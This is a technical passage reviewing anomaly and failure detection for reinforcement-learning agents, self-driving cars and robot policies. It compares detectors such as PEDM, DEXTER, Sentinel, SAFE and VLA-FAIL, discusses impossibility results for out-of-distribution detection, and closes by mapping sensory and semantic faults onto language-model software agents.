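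Despite these slips, DEEDEE leads DEXTER by an average of 5 percentage points in ARNO and 9 in ARNS. But DEEDEE had a tuning advantage, because its designers adjusted $\sigma$ on an extra set of 100 episodes. The paper does not specify whether those episodes contained anomalies. If they did, the designers fitted the detector partly to the kind of fault it then had to find, which they could not do for a disturbance nobody had anticipated.

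## Does any single detector catch both kinds of anomaly?

No detector can catch every possible change, so researchers can only test whether one detector covers a given list of sensory and semantic anomalies. In published comparisons, the best detector usually depends on the fault and its size, though one detector comes close to covering a whole list.

### The change a detector never flags

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 50 of 1,000 normal readings and accepts the other 950. An environment that produces only readings like those 950 is out of distribution, because 5% of the readings seen in training never occur there, but the detector never flags it. The detector's AUROC for this change is 0.475, slightly worse than chance.

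Moving the threshold does not help, because the same construction works on whatever the new threshold accepts. A detector with no false positives flags only readings that never occur in normal conditions, so it misses any change in how often normal readings occur.

The argument also applies to detectors with memory. If a detector raises a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes, an environment could produce only episodes like the other 99%. An operator might eventually notice the missing alarms, since 1,000 normal episodes should cause about ten false alarms, and the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. But counting alarms creates a new detector that treats 1,000 episodes as one case, and the argument applies to that detector too.

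An environment that merely lacks some unusual readings is rarely dangerous, so this argument alone gives little reason to worry, but the published proofs establish stronger results.

### What the proofs assume

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that for any anomaly score, there is some distribution other than the training one on which the detector does no better than random guessing, whatever the threshold. This holds even if the detector's designers know the training distribution exactly. The proof assumes that different inputs can share a score, which is true of almost any practical detector.

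For example, in the car with two speed sensors, the readings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) have the same Mahalanobis distance. Reversing both signs never changes the distance. Suppose a fault reverses both signs whenever the two readings add up to less than zero. The car now always appears to be going faster than average, but its scores have the same distribution as before, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the detector judges one input at a time and that anomalies can follow any distribution. They prove that no detector can be perfect if some anomalies look like normal inputs, but they consider such an overlap implausible for images. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles often assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models, because no one would expect a house number among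 the photographs, so a perfect model could tell the two apart.

Overlap between normal and anomalous data is harder to dismiss for agents. A delayed reading shows a state the agent was actually in, and a car that now skids on ice may have skidded in much the same way on a wet road in training. A better model of normal conditions cannot remove all detection errors in such cases.

Overlap also explains why the best detector depends on the anomaly. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input in normal conditions and $q(x)$ is its probability under one particular anomaly, the best possible score for that anomaly is the ratio

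$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Different anomalies have different $q$ and usually need different scores. For example, a speed reading close to the average is evidence against heavy sensor noise but evidence for a sensor frozen at its average value. A detector that sees one reading at a time has to score that reading low to catch the noise and high to catch the frozen sensor. A window of ten readings would reveal both faults, but other pairs of faults will require conflicting scores for the same window.

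Collecting more data helps only up to a point. In *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, Janssen (2000) studied tests of whether a sample comes from a given distribution. He showed that each test has high power (a high chance of detecting a departure from that distribution) in only a limited set of directions, which are fixed by the choice of test.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what an algorithm can learn from normal data alone. Their classifier must sort normal inputs into known classes and put everything else into one extra class. They call detection "learnable" if some algorithm, given enough training data, comes arbitrarily close to the best classifier in the family it chooses from.

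If the normal and anomalous data may follow any distributions, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of classifiers. The difficulty again comes from overlap, meaning inputs that occur both normally and as anomalies. The best rule accepts such inputs when anomalies are rare and flags them when anomalies are common. An algorithm trained only on normal data has no information about how common anomalies will be, so it produces the same rule in both cases.

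Fang and colleagues found that detection can fail even when normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap. Their proof of this assumes that the family of classifiers has limited complexity, that it could flag any given input, and that its classifiers can accept infinitely many inputs. Detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when anomalous images clearly differ from normal ones in both content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so they do not depend on how researchers measure error.

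These proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every conceivable change, but they don't rule out a detector that catches both ice on the camera and ice on the road. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different scenarios. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any analysis of a detector has to specify which anomalies the detector is meant to catch.

### DEXTER and PEDM on the same faults

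Nasvytis and colleagues compared two detectors, PEDM and DEXTER, on the faults that Haider and colleagues had designed for PEDM. PEDM checks each transition against a dynamics model, while DEXTER looks for unusual patterns in ten-step windows of observations. The comparison covered five types of fault in Cartpole and Reacher, each in a minor and a severe version. All of these faults are semantic anomalies, so the comparison doesn't test whether either detector also catches sensory ones.

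The average AUROCs over the five faults show a clear split.

| Task and size of fault | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, minor | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Cartpole, severe | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Reacher, minor | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Reacher, severe | 0.89 | 0.68 |

DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM for nine of the ten minor faults, and PEDM had the higher AUROC for nine of the ten severe ones. With random noise in Cartpole's actions, for example, DEXTER scored 0.75 and PEDM 0.66 when the noise was minor, but DEXTER scored 0.55 and PEDM 0.98 when it was severe. The exceptions were a minor constant shift in Cartpole's actions, where PEDM scored 0.82 and DEXTER 0.76, and a severe change of body mass in Reacher, where DEXTER scored 0.73 and PEDM 0.56. *DEEDEE* lists 0.88 for DEXTER in the Reacher case, probably a copying error, but either figure is higher than PEDM's.

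PEDM's improvement with severity makes sense, because larger faults cause larger prediction errors. DEXTER did worse on the severe version in nine of ten cases, which is strange because a fault that changes the physics by up to 100% should be easier to detect than one that changes it by 1%. Nasvytis and colleagues expected this split between the detectors because DEXTER needs a longer window to extract its features. The longer window might explain a slow response to severe faults, but not a better AUROC for minor ones.

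Another possible explanation is the rule of reporting the larger of AUROC and one minus AUROC. Suppose DEXTER's scores are highest at the start of each episode, as those of several simpler detectors were in Cartpole. A fault with no effect would then have a true AUROC of perhaps 0.25, because the later steps, which are labelled anomalous, have lower scores. The table would list this as 0.75. A severe fault would raise the later scores and might bring the true AUROC up to 0.45, which the table would list as 0.55, so detection would seem to get worse as the fault grew.

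The alarm times only partly fit this explanation. DEXTER+C raises an alarm only when scores are unusually high, so falling scores could not have caused its alarms, which came on average 42 to 54 steps after the onset of each minor fault. But these times are very similar for five different faults in two tasks, so DEXTER+C may be responding to something that all the test episodes share. Running both detectors on episodes without a fault would show how much of DEXTER's lead on minor faults is real.

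PEDM had a different problem with alarms. In Cartpole, PEDM+C detected the severe faults within 1 to 3 steps on average. In Reacher, it took 192 to 201 steps on average to raise an alarm for severe changes to the size of the actions, constant shifts in the actions and outside forces, even though PEDM's AUROC for these anomalies was 0.95 to 0.98. A missed anomaly counts as the full episode, about 200 steps, so PEDM+C missed nearly all of them. A few large spikes in the calibration data could have pushed its threshold too high.

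*DEEDEE* gives mixed support for the split between minor and severe faults. In Reacher, its two-feature detector behaved like DEXTER, beating PEDM on four of the five minor faults and losing to it on four of the five severe ones. But in Pusher, DEXTER beat PEDM on all ten faults. The Pusher figures look doubtful, because seven of PEDM's ten AUROCs are exactly 0.80, seven of DEXTER's are exactly 0.85, and most faults have the same AUROC in their minor and severe versions.

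### Comparing the same moment in two flights

*OOD-RL-Bench* includes the missing check on episodes without a fault, and tests sensory and semantic anomalies side by side. It uses an agent trained to land the simulated spacecraft in LunarLander. The benchmark fits eight detectors on 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps, then tests them on nine faults, with 20 runs per fault. Every fault begins at step 166 and lasts for the remaining 334 steps.

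Seven of the detectors use methods mentioned earlier: PEDM, time-series features from a moving window, kernel density estimation, ensemble disagreement, an autoencoder, the Mahalanobis distance and CUSUM. The eighth, Lyapunov divergence, measures how quickly a trajectory moves away from similar ones in the training data.

To check for drift, the researchers labelled the later steps of normal runs as anomalous, so a sound detector should have an AUROC of 0.5. Lyapunov divergence had 0.812, and PEDM, ensemble disagreement, the Mahalanobis distance, time-series features and CUSUM all had between 0.64 and 0.68, because the scores of all six rose as the flight went on. The scores from kernel density estimation fell, giving an AUROC of 0.376, which the convention of Nasvytis and colleagues would turn into 0.624.

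The researchers removed this advantage with matched-time scoring. They paired each run that had a fault with a normal run started from the same random seed, and compared the detector's scores at the same step in both, such as step 300. Lyapunov divergence averaged an AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared steps before and after the onset, but only 0.539 with matched times, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from differences between early and late steps in the flight. PEDM fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, which was the highest matched-time average of the eight detectors.

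### The best detector for each fault

The table gives the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault. The kinds follow the definitions of Nasvytis and colleagues.

| Fault | Kind | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | sensory | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | sensory | time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
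| Readings shuffled in time | sensory | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings that jump to a new level and vary more | sensory | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings that arrive up to ten steps late | sensory | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine that repeats an old action | semantic | kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement larger than normal | semantic | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
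| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | semantic | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movements that gradually grow larger | semantic | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Four of the five sensory faults were easy to detect, and a detector that monitors observations did best on each. PEDM did best on three of the four semantic faults. The exceptions were late readings, a sensory fault that a dynamics model detected best, and a stuck engine, a semantic fault that a density model detected best.

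Late readings look normal to a density model. PEDM can compare them with the agent's current action, but the signal is weak. If every reading is late by the same amount, successive readings still follow each other normally, and only the action fails to match them. That mismatch disappears whenever the agent repeats the same action for a while.

The stuck engine changes how the spacecraft responds to commands, so a dynamics model should be able to detect it. But the predicted and actual motion differ only when the agent commands a different action from the one the engine is repeating. The wrong thrust also pushes the spacecraft into positions and speeds it rarely reached in training, which the density model detects. The researchers warn that this does not diagnose the engine fault. The density model would probably react the same way if a gust of wind had pushed the spacecraft there.

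"Sensory" and "semantic" describe where a fault enters the loop between agent and environment, but a detector can respond only to the fault's effects on the data. A sensor fault can change how readings respond to actions while each reading still looks normal, and a mechanical fault can produce strange readings within a few steps. Designers therefore can't cover both kinds simply by choosing one detector for each.

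The fault that affected only the main engine was the hardest of all, although its designers intended it as the most rigorous test for models that take account of actions. Part of the difficulty may lie in the labels. Every step after the onset counts as anomalous, including steps when the main engine is off and the physics is normal. If the engine fires on a quarter of the steps, and a detector recognises all of those but cannot tell the rest from normal flight, its AUROC is

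$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625.$$

PEDM may therefore detect the fault well and still score 0.636 because the fault is usually inactive. *OOD-RL-Bench* does not report how often the engine fired, so it is equally possible that PEDM detects the fault poorly.

Judged by ranking alone, PEDM covered this list of faults almost as well as all eight detectors together. Using the best detector for each fault would give an average AUROC of 0.893, only 0.02 above PEDM's. On the five faults where another detector was best, PEDM still averaged about 0.95.

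### Good ranking with late alarms

PEDM was also the slowest detector to raise an alarm. Its delay averaged 272 of the 334 steps after the onset, counting a missed fault as 334. It never raised an alarm for the fault that affected only the main engine. Time-series features had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.839, but their delay averaged 49 steps.

Much of this difference comes from how the thresholds were set. Most detectors raised an alarm when a score exceeded a high percentile of the normal scores, but PEDM raised one only when its score exceeded the maximum in its held-out normal data. The same rule had set PEDM's threshold too high in HalfCheetah. Under a fault, PEDM's scores were usually higher than in the matching normal flight but still below that maximum.

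When every movement was larger than normal, the two detectors ranked the steps almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.927 for PEDM and 0.899 for time-series features. But time-series features raised an alarm after 27 steps on average, while PEDM took 297, so an operator who chose by AUROC alone would have had almost no warning.

A short detection delay can also be misleading. CUSUM was the fastest detector for the main-engine fault, with an average delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.470. Since its scores during the fault were no higher than in normal flight, its alarms were probably false.

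If thresholds were set to catch 95% of anomalous steps, PEDM would flag the fewest normal steps, 38% on average, just ahead of time-series features. For the stuck engine, the density model would flag 51% of normal steps despite its AUROC of 0.919. These rates are far too high for practical use, but most operators don't need to catch 95% of the steps after a fault. A monitor that flagged only one in 20 of them, at random, would still raise its first alarm after about 20 steps.

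### One spacecraft and one agent

*OOD-RL-Bench* presents these results as a demonstration of its software rather than a full comparison of detectors. All the figures come from one trained agent in one simple environment, whose state is eight numbers. Detectors that work well on eight numbers, especially kernel density estimation, may fail on camera images. With 20 runs per fault, PEDM's lead of 0.035 over time-series features might not hold if the experiment were repeated.

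The sensory faults were also less realistic than the semantic ones. The agent flew with the semantic faults and reacted to them, but the researchers added the sensory faults afterwards to recordings of normal flights. In a real flight, the agent would steer by the corrupted readings, which would also change its path. A delayed reading might then be easier to detect, because an agent that reacts late could start to swing from side to side.

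The choice and size of the faults favoured PEDM. They did not include slight, correlated noise, on which PEDM performed close to chance in most of the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues. The fault that enlarged every movement multiplied each change in the spacecraft's state by 2.2. When the researchers reduced this factor to 1.15, PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.608, which is consistent with its weak results on minor faults in Cartpole and Reacher. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication in any environment.

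## How do robot monitors catch failures that sensor and physics checks miss?

Most monitors detect nothing wrong when a self-driving car meets a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The car's camera works, the lights are real traffic lights, and the brakes slow the car as its dynamics model predicts. Only the combination of truck and traffic lights misleads the car, which makes the truck a contextual anomaly. A learned robot policy can also fail in an ordinary scene, for example by repeatedly reaching for an empty part of the table. To catch such failures, a monitor has to assess what a scene means for the robot's task or how the robot is behaving.

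### Describing the scene to a language model

People recognise odd combinations easily, and Elhafsi and colleagues expected that a language model trained on a vast range of human writing might do so too. Their monitor carries out three steps twice a second:

1. OWL-ViT, an object detector that can search an image for anything named in words, lists what the car's camera shows, with some context such as "near the road".
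2. A program inserts the list into a prompt, along with instructions and worked examples.
3. A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, works through the objects one by one and then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

For each object, the worked examples show whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. One example is a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which the car might mistake for a green light.

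The researchers tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 20 ordinary drives and 49 with an anomaly. The strange objects in the table were an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot and a train, each in the lane next to the car. The last two columns give the results when the language model received correct descriptions instead of the object detector's.

| Scene | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Caught, correct descriptions | False alarms, correct descriptions |
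|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | – | 9% | – | 3% |
| Ordinary traffic lights | – | 46% | – | 15% |
| Stop signs on billboards | 94% | 14% | 100% | 4% |
| Traffic lights on trucks | 84% | 20% | 100% | 6% |
| Strange objects | 100% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 92% | 22% | 100% | 8% |

Most of the errors came from the object detector. For instance, it described one real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard, perhaps because the simulator's lighting made the background look flat. The language model also made mistakes. It flagged a building by the road because the building might block the car's view, and it accepted a stop sign on a billboard as normal because a self-driving car should obey stop signs. When the researchers changed the order of the objects in these two prompts, both answers flipped.

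Even 8% is a high rate of false alarms. At two checks per second, it amounts to one about every six seconds of driving.

The columns also measure different things. An anomaly counts as caught if the monitor raises an alarm at any point while the anomaly is in view, but the false alarm rate is calculated per check. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, or ten checks, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of checks would catch it 92% of the time, the same rate as in the table.

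Chance still probably doesn't explain the results. With correct descriptions, the language model caught all such anomalies, while random alarms on 8% of checks would catch only 57%. A monitor using Mahalanobis distance on an object detector's internal features had nearly the same overall false alarm rate as the language model (21%) but caught only 48% of the anomalies. SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain the object detector is, caught 30% with false alarms on 7% of checks. Neither method suits a scene in which the detector correctly and confidently recognises a stop sign on a billboard.

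The language model could not replace these methods, however. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested whether each monitor could catch the object detector's mistakes, such as misnamed objects. SCOD flagged 80% of the mistakes and 46% of the correct detections. The language model flagged 9% of the mistakes and 42% of the correct detections, which is worse than guessing.

### Twelve real driving failures

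*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) replaced simulated scenes with images of 12 real situations that automated cars had handled badly. These include lines of road salt that resemble lane markings, a horse-drawn wagon, and a traffic officer directing cars by hand. OWL-ViT again described each scene, and four language models classified it and rated their confidence.

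The models usually recognised the anomalies, but their confidence varied widely. For the truck with traffic lights, the ratings ranged from 18% to 85%. For the traffic officer, two models gave ratings above 80% and the other two gave 10% or less. Larger models were not always more confident. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave the highest or joint highest rating in seven cases, more than a model with 70 billion did.

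The test is weak evidence of how such a monitor would perform on the road. It contained no normal scenes, so a program that labelled everything anomalous would have scored perfectly. The researchers had also given the object detector phrases that described the twelve anomalies, such as "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs". When a phrase like that appears in the description, the monitor has little left to infer, and nobody can write such a phrase in advance for an anomaly they haven't anticipated.

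### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

A language model that reasons step by step may answer too late for a moving robot. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports an average delay of 19 seconds for GPT-4 over a network connection, during which a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second would cover about 47 metres. Newer models and connections may be faster, but the paper's method works for any delay with a known upper limit. It uses a fast check to detect that something is unusual and a slower one to decide whether it matters.

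The fast check uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before deployment, the designers compute and store an embedding $e_i$ for each scene from the robot's normal operation. In use, the monitor computes the embedding $e_t$ of the current scene and looks for the closest match:

$$s_t = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

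The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A scene that closely resembles a stored one therefore scores near −1, and an unfamiliar scene scores higher. The alarm threshold is the score that 95% of the normal scenes fall below. To set it, the designers compare each normal scene only with the others, because it would match itself perfectly.

The object detector and a 110-million-parameter embedding model together took 53 milliseconds per check on a small computer that a drone can carry, or nearly 19 checks per second. Once its stored examples covered enough of the objects found in normal operation, the fast check was more accurate than GPT-4 on text descriptions of warehouse, driving and air-taxi scenes. The variety of the examples mattered more than their number.

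In the simulated driving scenes from the earlier study, a larger embedding model, Mistral, caught 95% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5%, while the small model caught only 69% at the same false alarm rate. Mistral is more accurate but slower, taking about 0.32 seconds per scene, 11 times as long as the small model. Both versions of the monitor received correct object descriptions in this test.

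When the fast check raises an alarm, a larger language model decides whether the robot can continue or should switch to one of several prepared recovery actions. In the air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose to intervene for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, did so for 52% and 46%, so its decisions barely differed between the two.

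Another experiment used a real drone that had to land on a red box. A keyboard on the ground, which the drone had never encountered, set off the fast check, and the language model let the landing continue. When another drone was sitting on the red box, the model diverted the landing to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it had the drone hover. Because the language model reviews the fast check's alarms, a harmless change makes the robot cautious for a few seconds but doesn't make it abandon its task.

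### Keeping the escape routes open

A recovery action is useless if the robot can no longer carry it out by the time the language model answers. A drone that keeps flying at full speed may have passed the spare landing site by then. Sinha and colleagues therefore used model predictive control, in which the robot plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

At every step, the controller computes one route towards the goal and a recovery route to each available refuge. All the recovery routes are identical for the first $K$ steps, where $K$ is the longest time the language model may take to respond. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared section, usually slowing down. When the answer arrives, the drone either returns to its task or follows the branch to the chosen refuge.

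In 500 simulated scenarios, the controller planned four seconds ahead and allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model to answer. The drone always reached the refuge the model chose. It succeeded in only 23% of scenarios when the controller planned recovery routes but ignored the waiting time, and in 15% when the controller planned a recovery only after the danger was confirmed.

The paper also proves that the drone will reach the chosen refuge within a fixed time of the alarm, assuming that the language model's answer arrives within $K$ steps and that the drone moves as its dynamics model predicts. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, but when the researchers timed real models reasoning step by step, even the faster GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average. A damaged rotor would break the second assumption by changing how the drone responds to its controls, so a drone with this monitor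 still needs a check on its physics. The proof also doesn't cover whether the refuge is suitable, which depends on the language model.

### Sentinel: erratic movement and stalled progress

Many robot arms use learned policies that can fail even when nothing in the scene is unusual. Diffusion policies, for example, refine random numbers step by step into a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. They can produce several good plans for the same scene, which makes their failures harder to recognise. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for such policies that treats erratic movement and lack of progress as separate problems.

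STAC, the check for erratic movement, compares successive chunks of predicted actions where they overlap. If a policy predicts eight actions, carries out four and then predicts eight more, it has predicted actions 5 to 8 twice. A large difference between the two predictions suggests that the policy is behaving inconsistently.

Comparing a single plan from each prediction would give false alarms. If half of a policy's plans pass to the left of a cup and half to the right, two randomly chosen plans will disagree half the time, although the policy has not changed. STAC instead draws many plans at each prediction and measures the distance $\hat D$ between the two distributions, which is close to zero in this case. It then adds up the distances over the episode:

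$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\left(\bar\pi_i, \tilde\pi_{i+1}\right)$$

Here $\bar\pi_i$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions from prediction $i$, $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ is their distribution from prediction $i+1$, and $j$ is the number of comparisons so far. As with CUSUM, small inconsistencies can accumulate and trigger an alarm. The designers set the threshold so that 95% of successful test runs finish with a total below it.

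A robot can act consistently while standing still or putting an object in the wrong place, so STAC misses these failures. Sentinel pairs STAC with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, but a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of the video, it classified every successful run as a failure.

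Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its halves does. The table shows the share of failed runs caught and, in brackets, the share of successful runs with a false alarm. In the first task, two simulated robots close a box and the failures are mostly erratic. In the second, a real robot pushes a chair.

| Task | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 99% (6%) | 77% (9%) | 100% (13%) |
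| Pushing a chair | 80% (10%) | 90% (0%) | 100% (10%) |

In simulated tests where the robots mostly failed to make progress, STAC caught only 44% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

Agia reports that Sentinel detected more than 97% of unknown failures in simulated and real tasks. "Unknown" means that the designers used no examples of failures to build or calibrate the monitor. The real-world data come from ten failed and ten successful runs. A monitor that catches 75% of failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Agia also acknowledges that erratic movement and lack of progress may not cover every kind of failure, and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

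### Reading a robot model's internal features

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pot on the stove", and output robot actions. One model can attempt many tasks, including ones it was never trained on. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. A monitor that needs calibration runs for every task would therefore be unavailable on new tasks, where the robot fails most.

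STAC also slows down models of this size, because it draws many plans at each prediction (256 in the original version). Drawing ten plans instead of one made a VLA called π0 take about 1.5 times as long, and a related model, π0-FAST, take 2.2 times as long.

The *SAFE* detector uses features that the VLA already computes. When the researchers plotted features from π0-FAST's last layer, failed runs of different tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the features entered this region after the robot dropped a pot. The researchers then trained a small network on successful and failed runs to estimate the likelihood of failure from these features. They only had to label whether each run succeeded or failed, not when it went wrong.

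They tested the detector on new runs of the training tasks and on unseen tasks. The table shows AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones, averaged over simulated tests.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, scoring each step separately and adding up | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, using a network with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to the nearest stored features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
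| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| STAC with ten plans | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The two distance methods also used failed runs, scoring a feature higher if it was far from features of successful runs and close to features of failed ones. They did about as well as SAFE on familiar tasks, so the trained network's main benefit is that it transfers better to new tasks. STAC's low scores are weaker evidence, because it had far fewer plans than in its original tests. Its average also leaves out the OpenVLA model, which predicts one action at a time and so has no overlapping chunks.

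SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each prediction, but it requires someone to collect examples of failures. The researchers recorded 30 failed and 30 successful runs for each of 13 tasks in their experiments on a real robot arm. That is practical in a laboratory, but it would be expensive or dangerous for a robot whose failures break things.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two detectors that learn only from normal data, so it needs no examples of failures. Each detector uses a single plan per prediction.

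The feature detector computes the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA's last-layer features and those from its training data. Many VLAs, like diffusion policies, start each plan from random noise, so their features vary even when the image is the same. The detector removes this variation by always using the same noise. It computes a distance for each action in the chunk and takes the largest, so one unusual action is enough to raise the score.

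The consistency detector compares the overlapping parts of two successive chunks, as STAC does, but uses only one plan from each. It divides the difference by the robot's speed, because a gap of one centimetre matters more when a robot is inserting a plug than when it is swinging its arm across a table. A robot may also have good reason to change its plan once, so the detector averages over time:

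$$s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, \hat s_t$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the latest inconsistency. If the inconsistency jumps to a new level and stays there, the score takes seven predictions to cover half the distance. The feature detector needs no such averaging and can respond sooner.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. The researchers tested it with two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, in about 80 runs per task. The table shows results from three of the six real-world tasks. Each figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are real and the share of failures caught across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1.

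| Task and model | Consistency | Features | VLA-FAIL | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The consistency detector was better for stacking blocks, which requires precision, and the feature detector was better for the long drawer task. The combination beat both detectors in only two of these six rows, and for blocks it was clearly worse than consistency alone. But it beat the weaker detector in all six rows, which is useful when designers don't know which failure to expect. The figures are comparable only within a row, because this measure depends on how often the robot failed.

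### Why a shift is different from a failure

The fast embedding check detects unfamiliar scenes, while Sentinel and SAFE detect when the robot is failing. Seligmann and colleagues point out that neither condition implies the other, because a robot may cope with an unfamiliar scene or produce inconsistent actions when nothing looks unusual.

In the box-closing test, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes and shapes. At these rates, if the policy attempted 100 runs of each kind, a perfect shift detector that flagged every unfamiliar box and nothing else would flag 41 successful runs and miss 9 failures.

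| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar box (alarm) | 59 | 41 |
| Familiar box (no alarm) | 9 | 91 |

The detector correctly identifies whether each box is familiar, but it misses 9 of the 68 failures and raises false alarms in 41 of the 132 successful runs (31%). The real detectors in Agia's comparison that measured how unfamiliar the images were performed similarly. They flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box, and their overall false alarm rates were 30 to 32%. In runs with unfamiliar boxes, STAC, which ignores what the box looks like, flagged only 7% of the successes and caught 99% of the failures.

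A shift detector can also raise false alarms over harmless changes, such as a different road. Sinha and colleagues computed embeddings directly from camera images with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The false alarm rate was 5% when the stored examples came from the same simulated roads as the tests, but 57% when they came from other roads. Text descriptions avoid this problem because a car can be described as "a car on the road" on any street.

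A monitor that recognises the meaning of a scene may still not predict failure. Elhafsi and colleagues had a simulated robot arm put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. In half of the 500 runs, the object resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. A language model flagged 86% of these confusing objects and 16% of the harmless ones, which closely matched human judgement.

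Yet the language model's alarms had almost no connection with the outcome. Across both groups, the robot failed in 250 runs and succeeded in 250. The language model raised an alarm in 52% of the failures and 50% of the successes. The robot did sometimes mistake the spatula for a block, but it also failed in about 30% of runs with no extra object, often for no apparent reason. The language model could identify objects that might confuse a robot in general, but it had no information about this robot's weaknesses.

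Monitors that watch the robot's behaviour can miss a mistake that the robot acts on consistently. If a car brakes smoothly for a stop sign on a billboard, its plans stay consistent throughout, so nothing would trigger STAC's alarm. A vision-language model that checks progress might detect that the car has stopped, but with a 14-second delay, it would do so only after the car was already standing in the middle of the road.

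## What do these anomalies look like in language-model agents that use software?

Nasvytis and colleagues wrote their definitions for control tasks, such as balancing a pole or moving a robot arm. A language-model agent may search a database, edit files or click through a website. Its observations are tool outputs and screenshots, and its actions are tool calls, clicks and typed text. The state consists of files, records and open windows, and the transition dynamics are how the software changes them in response to an action.

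*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) separates software-agent faults that produce an error message from those that don't. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the sensory and semantic split, grouping disturbances by whether they alter observations, transitions or the state itself. Neither paper uses that exact split, so the mapping below is an interpretation of the control-task definitions, and the cases are invented.

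| Event | What changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns only the first part of a long file | what the agent reads | sensory |
| A floating caption hides part of the screenshot | what the agent sees | sensory |
| After an update, "delete" moves files to an archive but still replies "done" | what the action does to the files | semantic |
| A payment tool starts reading amounts in cents instead of dollars | how much money moves | semantic |
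| The agent starts at a login page instead of the desktop | the starting state | neither |

Some events fit two rows. A pop-up window hides a button from the agent, but it also receives the click meant for that button.

The same bug can also be sensory in one tool and semantic in another. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a real commercial search service with filters for seniority and company size. A search for vice-presidents returned 28,417 results when the company size was written as "51,200" and 160,884 when it was written as "51-200", the same number as with no company-size filter. The service had dropped the filter it could not parse, but it reported success each time.

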